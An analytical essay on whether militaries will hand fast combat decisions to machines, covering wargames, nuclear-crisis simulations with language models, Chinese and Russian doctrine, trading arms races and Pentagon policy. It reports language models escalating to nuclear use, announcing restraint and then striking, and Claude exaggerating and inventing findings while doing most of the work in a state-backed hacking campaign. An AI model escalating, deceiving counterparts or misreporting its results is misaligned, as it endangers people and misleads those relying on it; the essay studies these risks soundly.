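*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame that included autonomous systems. The game imagined a future crisis in East Asia between China on one side and the United States and Japan on the other. Human players could choose how much their drones and other systems did without them. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

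The players also switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve. Handing control to machines makes a threat more believable because people can no longer easily back down, which also makes a mistake harder to stop. A force might therefore hand decisions to fast machines in a crisis even when it does not need their speed.

Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed ships and aircraft may deter better than uncrewed ones. An attack on a crewed ship kills sailors, which makes retaliation more likely, so an enemy has more reason not to attack. The researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between governments, especially signals that one side wants to de-escalate. This was an inference about future machines that the game did not measure.

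A single game shows that people can imagine a path from fast machines to escalation and find it believable enough to follow, but it doesn't show how likely that path is. Players know that nobody will die, and the game's designers decide how its machines behave. There was no matching game with slower machines, so the escalation might have happened even without the fast ones. To test the effect of speed, researchers could run the same crisis many times with fast machines and many times with slow ones. If fast machines raised the chance of escalation from 20 to 50 percent, researchers would need about 40 games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That would be very expensive with human players, which is one reason to have language models play instead.

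### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In one of the first such studies, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models act for eight invented countries over 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, even when the scenario began without a conflict. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. According to the summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to the scenario's framing.

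Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, then ran a longer test. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced its own and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from about 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and notified only that model.

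In 95 percent of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or displays. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents pushed its already extreme choices to the top of the scale. The models could also choose from eight ways to back down, from a minimal concession to surrender, but none did, even when losing. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

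Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Without a deadline, it was passive and lost all four matches against other models. With one, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. In one match, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign just before time ran out. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. In another match, Claude read GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve and lost when it escalated. These examples fit RAND's worry about machines misreading signals of restraint, although people misread them too.

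The deadline games limited the number of turns but let a model take as long as it needed for each decision, so they are not evidence about speed. The deadline let a model see a final defeat coming. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from those without, as Payne acknowledges, and the samples are small. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 matches against other models, there would still have been about a 3 percent chance that none of them came in the four open-ended matches.

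All these simulations test how willing a model is to escalate, much more than they test the effect of deciding faster than an opponent. A test of speed could let one side move three times for every move by the other, or make one side commit before it had finished its analysis. Payne's tournament also had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have done better in the same games. The models had only a text description of each game to work from, and newer models may behave quite differently. The results are still a good reason not to hand crisis decisions to a model just because it is fast, since a system that never makes concessions will reach a dangerous point sooner if it moves faster.

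### Striking first and delegating nuclear decisions

A fast weapon can make a crisis more dangerous before anyone uses it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that the balance between nuclear rivals is stable only if each could still retaliate after being struck first. Anything that makes a disabling first strike seem possible weakens that balance.

Suppose a state expects damage *A* if it strikes first and a larger damage *B* if its enemy does, and thinks there is a probability *p* that the enemy is about to attack. Striking first costs *A*. Waiting costs *pB* on average, so striking first looks better when

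*p* > *A*/*B*

If both sides can retaliate whatever happens, striking first hardly reduces the damage a state suffers. The damage might be 95 percent of what it would suffer if the enemy struck first, so it would have to be at least 95 percent sure of an attack before it struck. If a fast strike could disable most of the enemy's weapons, that figure might fall to 20 percent, and the state would need to be only 20 percent sure. Each side also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which gives both a reason to think an attack more likely, so two governments that both want peace could frighten each other into war.

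This calculation depends on what leaders believe, so it can go wrong even if the fast machines make poor decisions. The specialists at RAND's meeting worried that better AI analysis of intelligence could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable. Horowitz and colleagues similarly argue that machine learning might help a state find mobile missiles and submarines, or its rivals might merely think so, and that a state that feels outmatched in conventional weapons may rely more on its nuclear ones. A state whose machines would miss half of an enemy's launchers could still provoke an attack if the enemy overestimated them.

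Fear of surprise has rarely been enough to start a war, however. The political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found only three in which one side attacked mainly because it expected the other to attack very soon: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the 1967 Arab-Israeli War. Political leaders usually have strong reasons to wait, including the blame they would face for starting a war. But those leaders mostly had days to think, so these cases are weak evidence of what they would do with ten minutes.

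A state that fears a disabling strike can also protect its ability to retaliate by delegating the decision. Horowitz and colleagues expect the countries least sure they could strike back to be the most willing to accept risky automation. The deterrence specialist Adam Lowther has argued that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", as quoted in Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. The reasoning is that an enemy has less to gain from killing the president if retaliation will follow anyway.

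In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if a nuclear strike killed its leaders. By most accounts, leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. This may have made the Soviet leadership more patient, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow their deaths have less need to launch on an uncertain warning. Delegating the final launch decision can therefore give leaders more time to assess a warning.

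Replacing the officers in the bunker with software would remove the last people who could doubt the alarm, as Petrov did. Suppose the software had a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake in any year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one false launch would be about 3 percent. If a false launch were as bad as an enemy attack, the software would be worth having only if it cut the yearly chance of an attack by more than 1 in 1,000. Nobody knows the chance of an attack nearly that precisely. Operating experience couldn't show that the software was safe enough either, because it would have to run for about 3,000 years without a false launch before anyone could be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000.

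## Whether rivals will accept worse decisions, and whether others must follow

The fifth premise of the speed argument is that a rival will hand combat decisions to machines even if the machines make worse decisions than people. In 2016, researchers could only guess whether this was true. Since then, they have studied what Chinese and Russian officers write about AI and what China's military asks companies to build, and the war in Ukraine has shown some of what Russia uses. The sixth premise, that others must then do the same, depends mainly on how much a slower military would lose.

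### What the Chinese military writes and buys

Authors in the PLA, China's armed forces, clearly want faster kill chains. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles that PLA-linked journals and newspapers published between January 2024 and July 2025. In one article, two authors from an air-defence brigade describe a system in which commanders would issue a list of targets, and software would compare the available weapons, assign one to each target and complete the kill chain by itself. But Wang and colleagues found only concepts like this, and no evidence that the PLA had used AI to speed up combat decisions in practice, though they found reports of AI in its warehouses much more easily.

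Writers in the same literature worry about bad machine decisions. They warn that an enemy could fool AI with fake signals, maps and videos, that models may invent facts, and that machines may make mistakes so unlike human ones that their users overlook them. In June 2026 an article in PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, warned that AI may flatter commanders by confirming what they already believe, the South China Morning Post reported. These writers want machines that decide both quickly and well. However, Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation or of AI acting beyond human control, so the PLA may be accepting risks that it has not examined, at least in public.

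PLA Daily also continues to say that the commander will decide. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the newspaper by keyword and found 45 articles in 2018 that explicitly gave a human commander the final say over AI, and 153 in 2025. Most of this increase reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share that gave commanders the final say rose only from about 5 to 6 percent. The newspaper prints nothing without official approval, so its articles are good evidence of the PLA's public position but a poor guide to what the PLA would do in a war.

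Some officers want to go further. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads a PLA engineering university, wrote in a leading Chinese defence journal that AI should automate decisions in real time, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*). Another article in the journal proposed that people and machines decide together.

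The PLA's purchases fit the second proposal better. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to companies in 2023 and 2024. Many were for decision support systems, and none was for a major weapon. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The paper does not cover classified requests, which would be the most likely to include autonomous weapons.

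Decision support can still leave people with little to decide. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. If each aircraft needed one decision every 10 minutes, the system's operator would have to make one every 7.5 seconds. The PLA could truthfully say that a person approved every attack, even if that person had only seconds to judge each one.

### Officers the Party does not trust

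Robert Work expected authoritarian governments to automate because they regard people as the weak link. Evidence from China partly supports this. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision support as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officers. The PLA lists five things that its officers often do badly, including judging a situation and handling the unexpected. If these officers are as weak as the PLA thinks, machines may let the PLA make decisions faster without making them worse.

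Leaders care about loyalty as well as skill. At a meeting in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for more unmanned technology and also said that "the barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command", according to Reuters' *China’s Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026). Nouwens's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* mentions AI-enabled command as a possible way around disloyal officers, since a machine has no political ambitions. But a weapon that decides in seconds also acts before anybody in Beijing can approve. A leader who fears losing control therefore has reason to automate his generals' work but also to keep machines from starting a fight by themselves.

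The Party's distrust could also make the machines worse. By early 2026, Xi had removed five of the six men he appointed to the top military commission in 2022. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will exaggerate how ready their units are, and that AI systems will then learn from the false reports. This would affect software that advises a general on whether his army can win, but hardly affect software that recognises ships from sensor data. PLA Daily discusses false reporting and poor training data, but Lim found no article connecting the purges to the data. If Lim is right, China could end up with fast, bad decisions without having chosen to accept them.

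### Russia's looser promise

Russia's official position leaves more room for delegation. According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Russia holds that people must answer for the use of force but that each state may choose how to control its weapons. A commander could meet this standard by planning the mission and keeping the ability to abort it, without approving each attack. The commander would then be on the loop rather than in it, and jamming could prevent them from intervening at all.

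Much of Russia's gain in speed has come from better connections. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes Glaz/Groza, a set of programs that link drones to artillery. The drone operator marks a target with one click, and the software sends the target's coordinates to a tablet and calculates how to aim the gun. After the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact and the software corrects the aim. This has cut the time between detection and impact from hours to minutes. The software replaced voice reports and manual calculations, but a person still chooses the target, so Russia did not have to accept worse decisions to become faster.

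Russian writers expect technology to replace people in military operations in the long term but insist on keeping people in the loop for now, according to CNAS (2024), an American think tank. Some weapons may already work without a person in the loop. *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, by the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner, reports that the Geran-4, a drone Russia unveiled in 2026, detects and strikes targets by itself. It is difficult to check how much the drone does without an operator. Russia may have designed it this way more to resist jamming than to gain speed, as with earlier self-guiding drones.

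Russia may also care little about some errors. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in Ukraine in 2025, according to the Lieber Institute's article, which accuses Russian forces of deliberately hunting civilians with drones under full human control. A military that behaves this way loses little, by its own standards, when a machine mistakes a family car for an army vehicle. In 2016, Kendall expected rivals to have this advantage. It would not extend to errors such as attacking Russia's own trucks, which would hurt Russia as much as they would hurt any other military.

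There is therefore good evidence that both countries want faster decisions and that Russia tolerates errors that harm people on the other side, but much less evidence that either country would accept errors that made it lose battles.

### The same question about the United States

Work imagined America's competitors going "to Terminators", but other governments can ask the same question about the United States. In March 2026, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, called for human control of all weapons that use AI, after reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of companies' AI and had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) quotes him as warning of "technological runaway". Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* reports that he also cited *The Terminator*,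 saying that its dystopia "could one day come true".

Jiang had an obvious interest in making the United States look reckless, but PLA researchers have raised a similar fear in their own journals. Wang and colleagues quote a group at China's National University of Defense Technology who worry that a "hegemonic country" with autonomous weapons would intervene abroad more readily because it would risk fewer of its own soldiers. The group also expects such weapons to start an arms race.

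Iran has already faced an enemy with much faster targeting, and it did not respond by building its own Maven. Its experience shows that a state can fight on for months without such a system. It doesn't prove that copying Maven would have been a mistake, because Iran probably could not have done so in time.

### A cyberattack with invented results

The clearest case of attackers accepting unreliable machine work to gain speed comes from espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic believed that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At its busiest, Claude made several requests a second, which no human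 team could match.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The hackers had to check its results, but they kept using it, and a few intrusions succeeded.

The hackers had good reason to tolerate this. Suppose a skilled person finds one real weakness a day, while a machine reports 20, half of them invented. If each report takes 10 minutes to check, the hacker has 10 real weaknesses after 3 hours and 20 minutes. A false report wastes 10 minutes and harms nobody on the attacker's side. The same error rate would be intolerable in a system that decided whether an approaching aircraft was hostile.

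Anthropic released few technical details, and some security researchers complained that they could not check its account. The case also involved spying rather than combat. It supports the fifth premise for tasks in which errors have minor consequences and people can discard them before they do damage.

### The security dilemma and a race in speed

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis defined the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer make its rivals less safe. This is not necessarily a problem for the state that moves first because, as the political scientist Charles Glaser pointed out, a less safe rival may also be easier to deter. But if the rival responds, they may both pay for new weapons and end up no safer than before.

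With cyber weapons, each side can see its own step as a response to the other's. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026) records a question about reported American plans to use AI to look for flaws in Chinese power grids. A person familiar with the Pentagon's position had called the plans "a response to what's coming out of China". The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that the United States had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace.

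In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre describes the same process in the pace of war, which he calls an "arms race in speed". He compares it to the evolution of predators and prey. If cheetahs and gazelles both become faster, cheetahs catch no more gazelles than before.

Scharre still denies that there is an AI arms race in the usual sense. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires military spending to grow abnormally fast in two or more rival countries because of their rivalry. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year, while in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent. In fiscal year 2020, AI research was far too small a part of the American defence budget to make total spending grow that fast. Even a tenfold increase in AI research spending since then, with nothing else changed, would have raised the whole budget by only about 6 percent. Scharre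 also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

Spending is a poor way to detect a race in speed, though. Switching a weapon from human approval to automatic fire may cost nothing, so two countries could give up control of their forces without changing their budgets.

Some Chinese writers think such changes are hard to resist. PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (October 2026) opens with Friedrich Engels's claim that technical advances force changes in warfare almost by themselves, often against commanders' will. If Engels was right, the sixth premise would follow almost automatically from the fifth. A simple game shows under what conditions the sixth premise does follow.

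### When it pays to follow

Suppose two states each choose between human pace, with people approving attacks, and machine pace, without human approval. If both keep to human pace, each gets a payoff of 3. If both choose machine pace, each gets 1, because neither has gained an advantage and accidents are more likely. A state that keeps to human pace against a machine-paced rival gets 0.

Now suppose that the machine-paced state gets 4 against a human-paced one. Each state then does better by automating, whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both automate and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Scharre fears.

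If automating against a restrained rival yields only 2, perhaps because the risk of accidents outweighs the gain, each state prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. But a state that expects its rival to automate will do the same, because 1 is still more than 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival shows restraint, restraint yields 3*p* on average and automating yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is more than one half. Two states that both want restraint can therefore both automate because neither trusts the other.

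Both versions assume that a slower state does very badly against fast machines. If the machines make bad enough decisions, the slower state might get a payoff of 2 instead of 0. Automating would then reduce its payoff from 2 to 1, so it should stay at human pace even if it is certain that its rival has automated. The rival might still automate if it expects a payoff of 4. In that case the fifth premise would be true and the sixth false.

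The pressure to follow thus depends on the third premise, that speed makes up for the loss of quality. In the earlier missile battle, the fleet that fired first finished ahead with a hit chance of 0.5 but behind with 0.3. A modest improvement in the machines could therefore turn a rival that others can safely ignore into one they must answer. The pressure already exists in missile defence, where people are often too slow. A state planning a campaign, however, would probably lose little by letting its generals think for another hour.

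Governments also act on what they believe they stand to gain or lose. A state that overestimates its rival's machines may follow when it doesn't need to. Military parades, enthusiastic articles and warnings from companies that sell AI to armies make such overestimates more likely.

Rivals meet more than once, which can make restraint easier. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each will switch to machine pace for good once the other does. A cheater gains 1 point in the first round and loses 2 in every later round, so restraint is the better choice if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. If the victim needs three rounds to notice the cheating, that chance has to be at least 69 percent. Cheating is hard to notice because a drone looks much the same from outside whether a person or a program chose its target. Repetition offers no protection if the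 first round could destroy one of the players.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people race each other by choosing Safe or Unsafe each round. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback after winning or drawing. If the maximum risk was 60 percent, for example, someone who chose Unsafe half the time ran a 30 percent risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, and the players didn't know when it would end.

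The researchers had expected players to be more cautious when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. The players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the effect is less certain than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one of the two full statistical models. In the other, the effect was smaller and not significant. The opponent's last move was a better predictor. Players' odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it, which is the kind of imitation the sixth premise predicts.

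Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled which strategies would spread if people copied successful players. When people copied success closely, always choosing Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10 percent. At 90 percent, the best strategy was to start with Safe and then respond to the opponent. In the model, as in the payoff example, a bad enough option stops being attractive even in a race.

In the experiment, the risk fell only on the player who took it. An army that automates also endangers its enemy and bystanders, so its leaders may count less of the harm as their own. But governments have more time to think and more to lose than people playing a short game.

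### What traders pay to be first

Economists have measured a race for speed in financial markets. High-frequency traders compete to react first when a price changes, and the winner takes the whole profit. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied what happens when the price of futures on the S&P 500 share index moves in Chicago. A fund in New York that tracks the same index briefly has the wrong price, and a fast trader can profit from the difference. As traders got faster, the typical length of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Scharre similarly fears that armies will spend money and give up control without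 gaining on each other.

Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used London Stock Exchange records that included the failed attempts of traders who came too late. Traders raced for the average large company's shares 537 times a day, or about once a minute. The winner usually beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. These races made up about a fifth of all trading, and the researchers estimated that they cost stock market investors worldwide around $5 billion a year.

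That large sum is spread over an enormous amount of trading. The cost in London was about 0.0042% of the value traded, or £42 on a trade of £1 million. A pension fund has no reason to buy faster cables to save £42, so most investors never join the race. They are like the state that gets 2 against a machine-paced rival. The traders who live off these races have to be fast because coming second earns them nothing.

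These studies measured the reward for speed but not whether the faster traders made worse decisions, so they cover only half of Work's question. They also suggest that the rules of a contest can create a race for speed. Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a fraction of a second and process them together, so that being a few millionths of a second faster would no longer matter, but armies have no central body that could do this for them.

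### The case against waiting

Some American officers think caution is the greater danger. Maggie Smith and Teddy MacDonald, two Army captains, argue in an article for the Modern War Institute that "short-term risk aversion is really long-term risk seeking". They compare militaries to makers of self-driving cars. A company that puts imperfect cars on the road early collects experience that more careful companies lack. Smith and MacDonald expect China to gain similarly from AI because it has more data and fewer privacy concerns. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has also said the Pentagon used too little AI in the past and must now integrate it rapidly.

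Caution has certainly led to deaths before. The crew of USS *Stark* had left the ship's automatic gun on standby when two missiles hit. If autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers, as Robert Work hoped in 2021, each year of delay will lead to deaths that they could have prevented.

Delay is also dangerous because catching up takes years. Suppose a rival's machines will be good enough to win battles in five years, and that building similar machines and training people to use them takes four. A military that starts next year will be ready in time, but one that waits until the rival's machines are good enough will be vulnerable for four years. To avoid this, a military has to start while the machines are still bad, even though the payoff example seems to suggest that nobody needs to follow at that stage.

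This is a strong argument for building and testing such machines, but a weaker one for letting them decide. A military can develop an automatic mode and leave it switched off, as crews often do with air defences. But a rival can't be sure it will stay off, so even this precaution may feed the security dilemma. Smith and MacDonald themselves warn that adopting the technology too early would endanger American values.

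Hurrying can also produce a machine that doesn't work. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to stay on schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow pattern, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. If a fault shows up in one test out of 100, running 33 tests instead of 103 cuts the chance of finding it from 64 percent to 28 percent.

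Cutting such corners also doesn't guarantee that a military gets its weapons early. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, which a senior Pentagon official later called "acquisition malpractice". The plane still took 25 years to go from first idea to first deployment.

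## How militaries can respond

Robert Work asked how the United States would respond to faster machines, and the speed argument leads to only one answer, which is to match them. Armed forces, lawmakers and researchers have proposed several others, mostly by disputing an earlier premise of the argument. A military can combine responses, and the United States is trying several at once, though some of them interfere with each other.

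### Matching the rival

A military that matches its rival accepts the speed argument in full. The closest thing to an official statement of this position is the Pentagon's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). In this memorandum, dated 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and wrote, under the heading "Speed Wins", that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how well a system pursues the aims people intend, so he was prepared to accept machines that sometimes pursue the wrong aims.

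Hegseth was mostly writing about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, so this is a less direct answer to Work's question than it sounds. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and monthly reports on how fast seven "pace-setting projects" were moving. One of these, Agent Network, is more relevant to decision speed because it covers AI agents that help to manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He did not order the armed forces, in the public text, to remove people from decisions to fire. How quickly an army adopts AI doesn't determine how quickly it fires. It can use newly adopted AI to check its target lists more carefully, and a Patriot battery can fire in seconds with decades-old software.

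The main objection is that Hegseth would give up testing and certification, which he listed among the "blockers" to eliminate. He also set up a board that can waive any requirement not written into law. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he describes such barriers as "operational risks". His reply to the objection, in the memorandum, is that he expected soldiers who use a system to find its faults and developers to fix them within days.

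Staff can learn a tool's common faults by using it. Suppose they make 100 plans a day with a tool that makes a certain mistake once in 50 plans. They will see the mistake about twice on the first day. If the mistake occurs once in 100,000 plans, and a new model replaces the old one every month, there is only a 3 percent chance that anyone sees it before the model changes. The staff then have to start again with a model whose rare faults may be different. Tests should catch a fault such as recommending an attack on a neutral ship before the tool is used in the field.

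Hegseth also told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), Anthropic refused changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures against the company.

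On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone projects under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should be partly ready by 1 October 2027, though Congress must pass a law to create a new command of this kind. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, "while winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on stopping a weapon than the weapon cost. This approach relies mainly on numbers, but it may still push the armed forces towards faster machine decisions, because a force flying 10,000 drones will not have a pilot for each one.

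The project to create the command is named after Agincourt, where English archers beat a larger French army in 1415, though Vincent points out that France won the Hundred Years' War.

### Limits set beforehand

A narrower response is to accept the third premise, that speed can outweigh quality, only for fights in which people are too slow to act at all. Militaries use automatic weapons in those fights, and people decide in advance where, when and against what the weapons may be used.

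The main American rule of this kind, Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not define "appropriate". The directive constrains weapons mainly through a review. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it goes into service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of these waivers.

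Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the directive restrains anyone. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office that rewrote it in 2023, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through the senior review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous enough to need it, or the Pentagon had granted waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials were no more forthcoming after the rewrite.

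Work thought the directive too vague about what happens in combat. In April 2021 he proposed seven principles to add to it, in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Shortened, they are:

1. A responsible human chain of command oversees any use of such weapons and sets the objectives and limits.
2. Only people decide to start a sequence of actions that may kill someone, and this includes switching on an autonomous weapon.
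3. People cannot transfer responsibility for the use of force to machines.
4. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must know enough about its performance, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present.
5. Once a person has started an attack, the weapon may complete it alone, within set limits of space and time.
6. An attack that follows directly from a deliberate and lawful human decision meets the standard of appropriate judgement, so keeping a person in or on the loop is optional.
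7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving, and must have any unintended attack on noncombatants investigated.

These principles partly answer the question Work asked in 2016. He would let a machine finish an attack as fast as it can, but never begin one. He argued against constant supervision using the example of a bomb that flies to a group of armoured vehicles and releases 40 small warheads, each of which picks its own vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 people. He also feared that commanders who had to supervise every step would go back to unguided weapons, which miss more often and kill more bystanders.

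One objection is that a single human decision could authorize a great deal of killing. If an officer switches on a hundred drones over a city for a week, every attack they make follows from a deliberate human decision. Work would probably reply that the officer breaks the fourth principle, because nobody can know days in advance who will be in the street. But he gave no figures for the acceptable area or period, so the protection depends on the limits each commander sets.

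Militaries can reduce the risk of mistaken attacks by narrowing the area a weapon searches. CNAS describes LOCAAS, a small American missile that could search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never put it into service because leaders thought it too likely to attack the wrong thing. Suppose each square mile contains one civilian truck, and the missile would mistake one truck in 100 for a launcher. The chance that it would mistake at least one truck in the 62 square miles for a launcher is 46 percent. If better intelligence narrows the search to 6 square miles, the chance falls to 6 percent.

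Delay can make a missile's search for its target more dangerous. The Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, of the early 1980s, flew to a ship's expected position and, if it found nothing there, searched the area the ship could have reached. A ship moving at 56 kilometres an hour can be anywhere in a circle of about 2,500 square kilometres after half an hour, and of 9,900 after an hour. If officers spend a second half-hour confirming that the ship is hostile, the missile may have to search an area four times as large, with more fishing boats it could hit. In this case a quicker decision to launch is also safer, provided the officers have identified the right ship.

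If a rival refuses to accept such limits, that matters less than it seems to, because the exception for fights that are too fast for people covers more fights as the enemy gets faster. If new missiles cut a ship's warning from five minutes to 30 seconds, the crew may automate its defence against them, but the missiles are no reason to automate the choice of which port to bomb.

American politicians are pressing both to loosen these limits and to keep them. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a new version of the directive to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The memorandum also requires AI to be reliable and controllable and holds commanders personally accountable, Small Wars Journal (2026) reports. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect soldiers and allies if it shortened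 testing or left operators less room for judgement. The 90-day deadline for the new version passed on 3 September, apparently without one, so the January 2023 version seems to be still in force.

Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a bill that would write the directive's review into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require weapons to have a way for people to intervene or stop them, and to keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It relies on an office for realistic testing, and the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two thirds.

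### When approval becomes a formality

Militaries can pair the machine with a person. If the machine decides worse than people in some respect, the person may catch its errors, and the force keeps most of the machine's speed.

The person catches more of the machine's errors if they judge each case independently. Suppose an officer and a machine each have to say whether a vehicle is hostile, each is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will both be wrong 1 percent of the time. They will disagree 18 percent of the time, and those cases need a closer look. If the officer instead copies the machine's answer half the time, they will both be wrong 5.5 percent of the time. An officer who always copies the machine will catch none of its errors.

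*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, which is known as automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, giving officers only a short course on AI could make automation bias worse. But the participants were members of the public, and their mistakes put no real aircraft at risk.

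In a 2012 review of evidence from medical workers doing their own jobs, Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from a computer made users about 26 percent more likely to decide wrongly than no advice did. Training may change this. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and argued that the two services' different habits and training affected how much their crews relied on similar automation.

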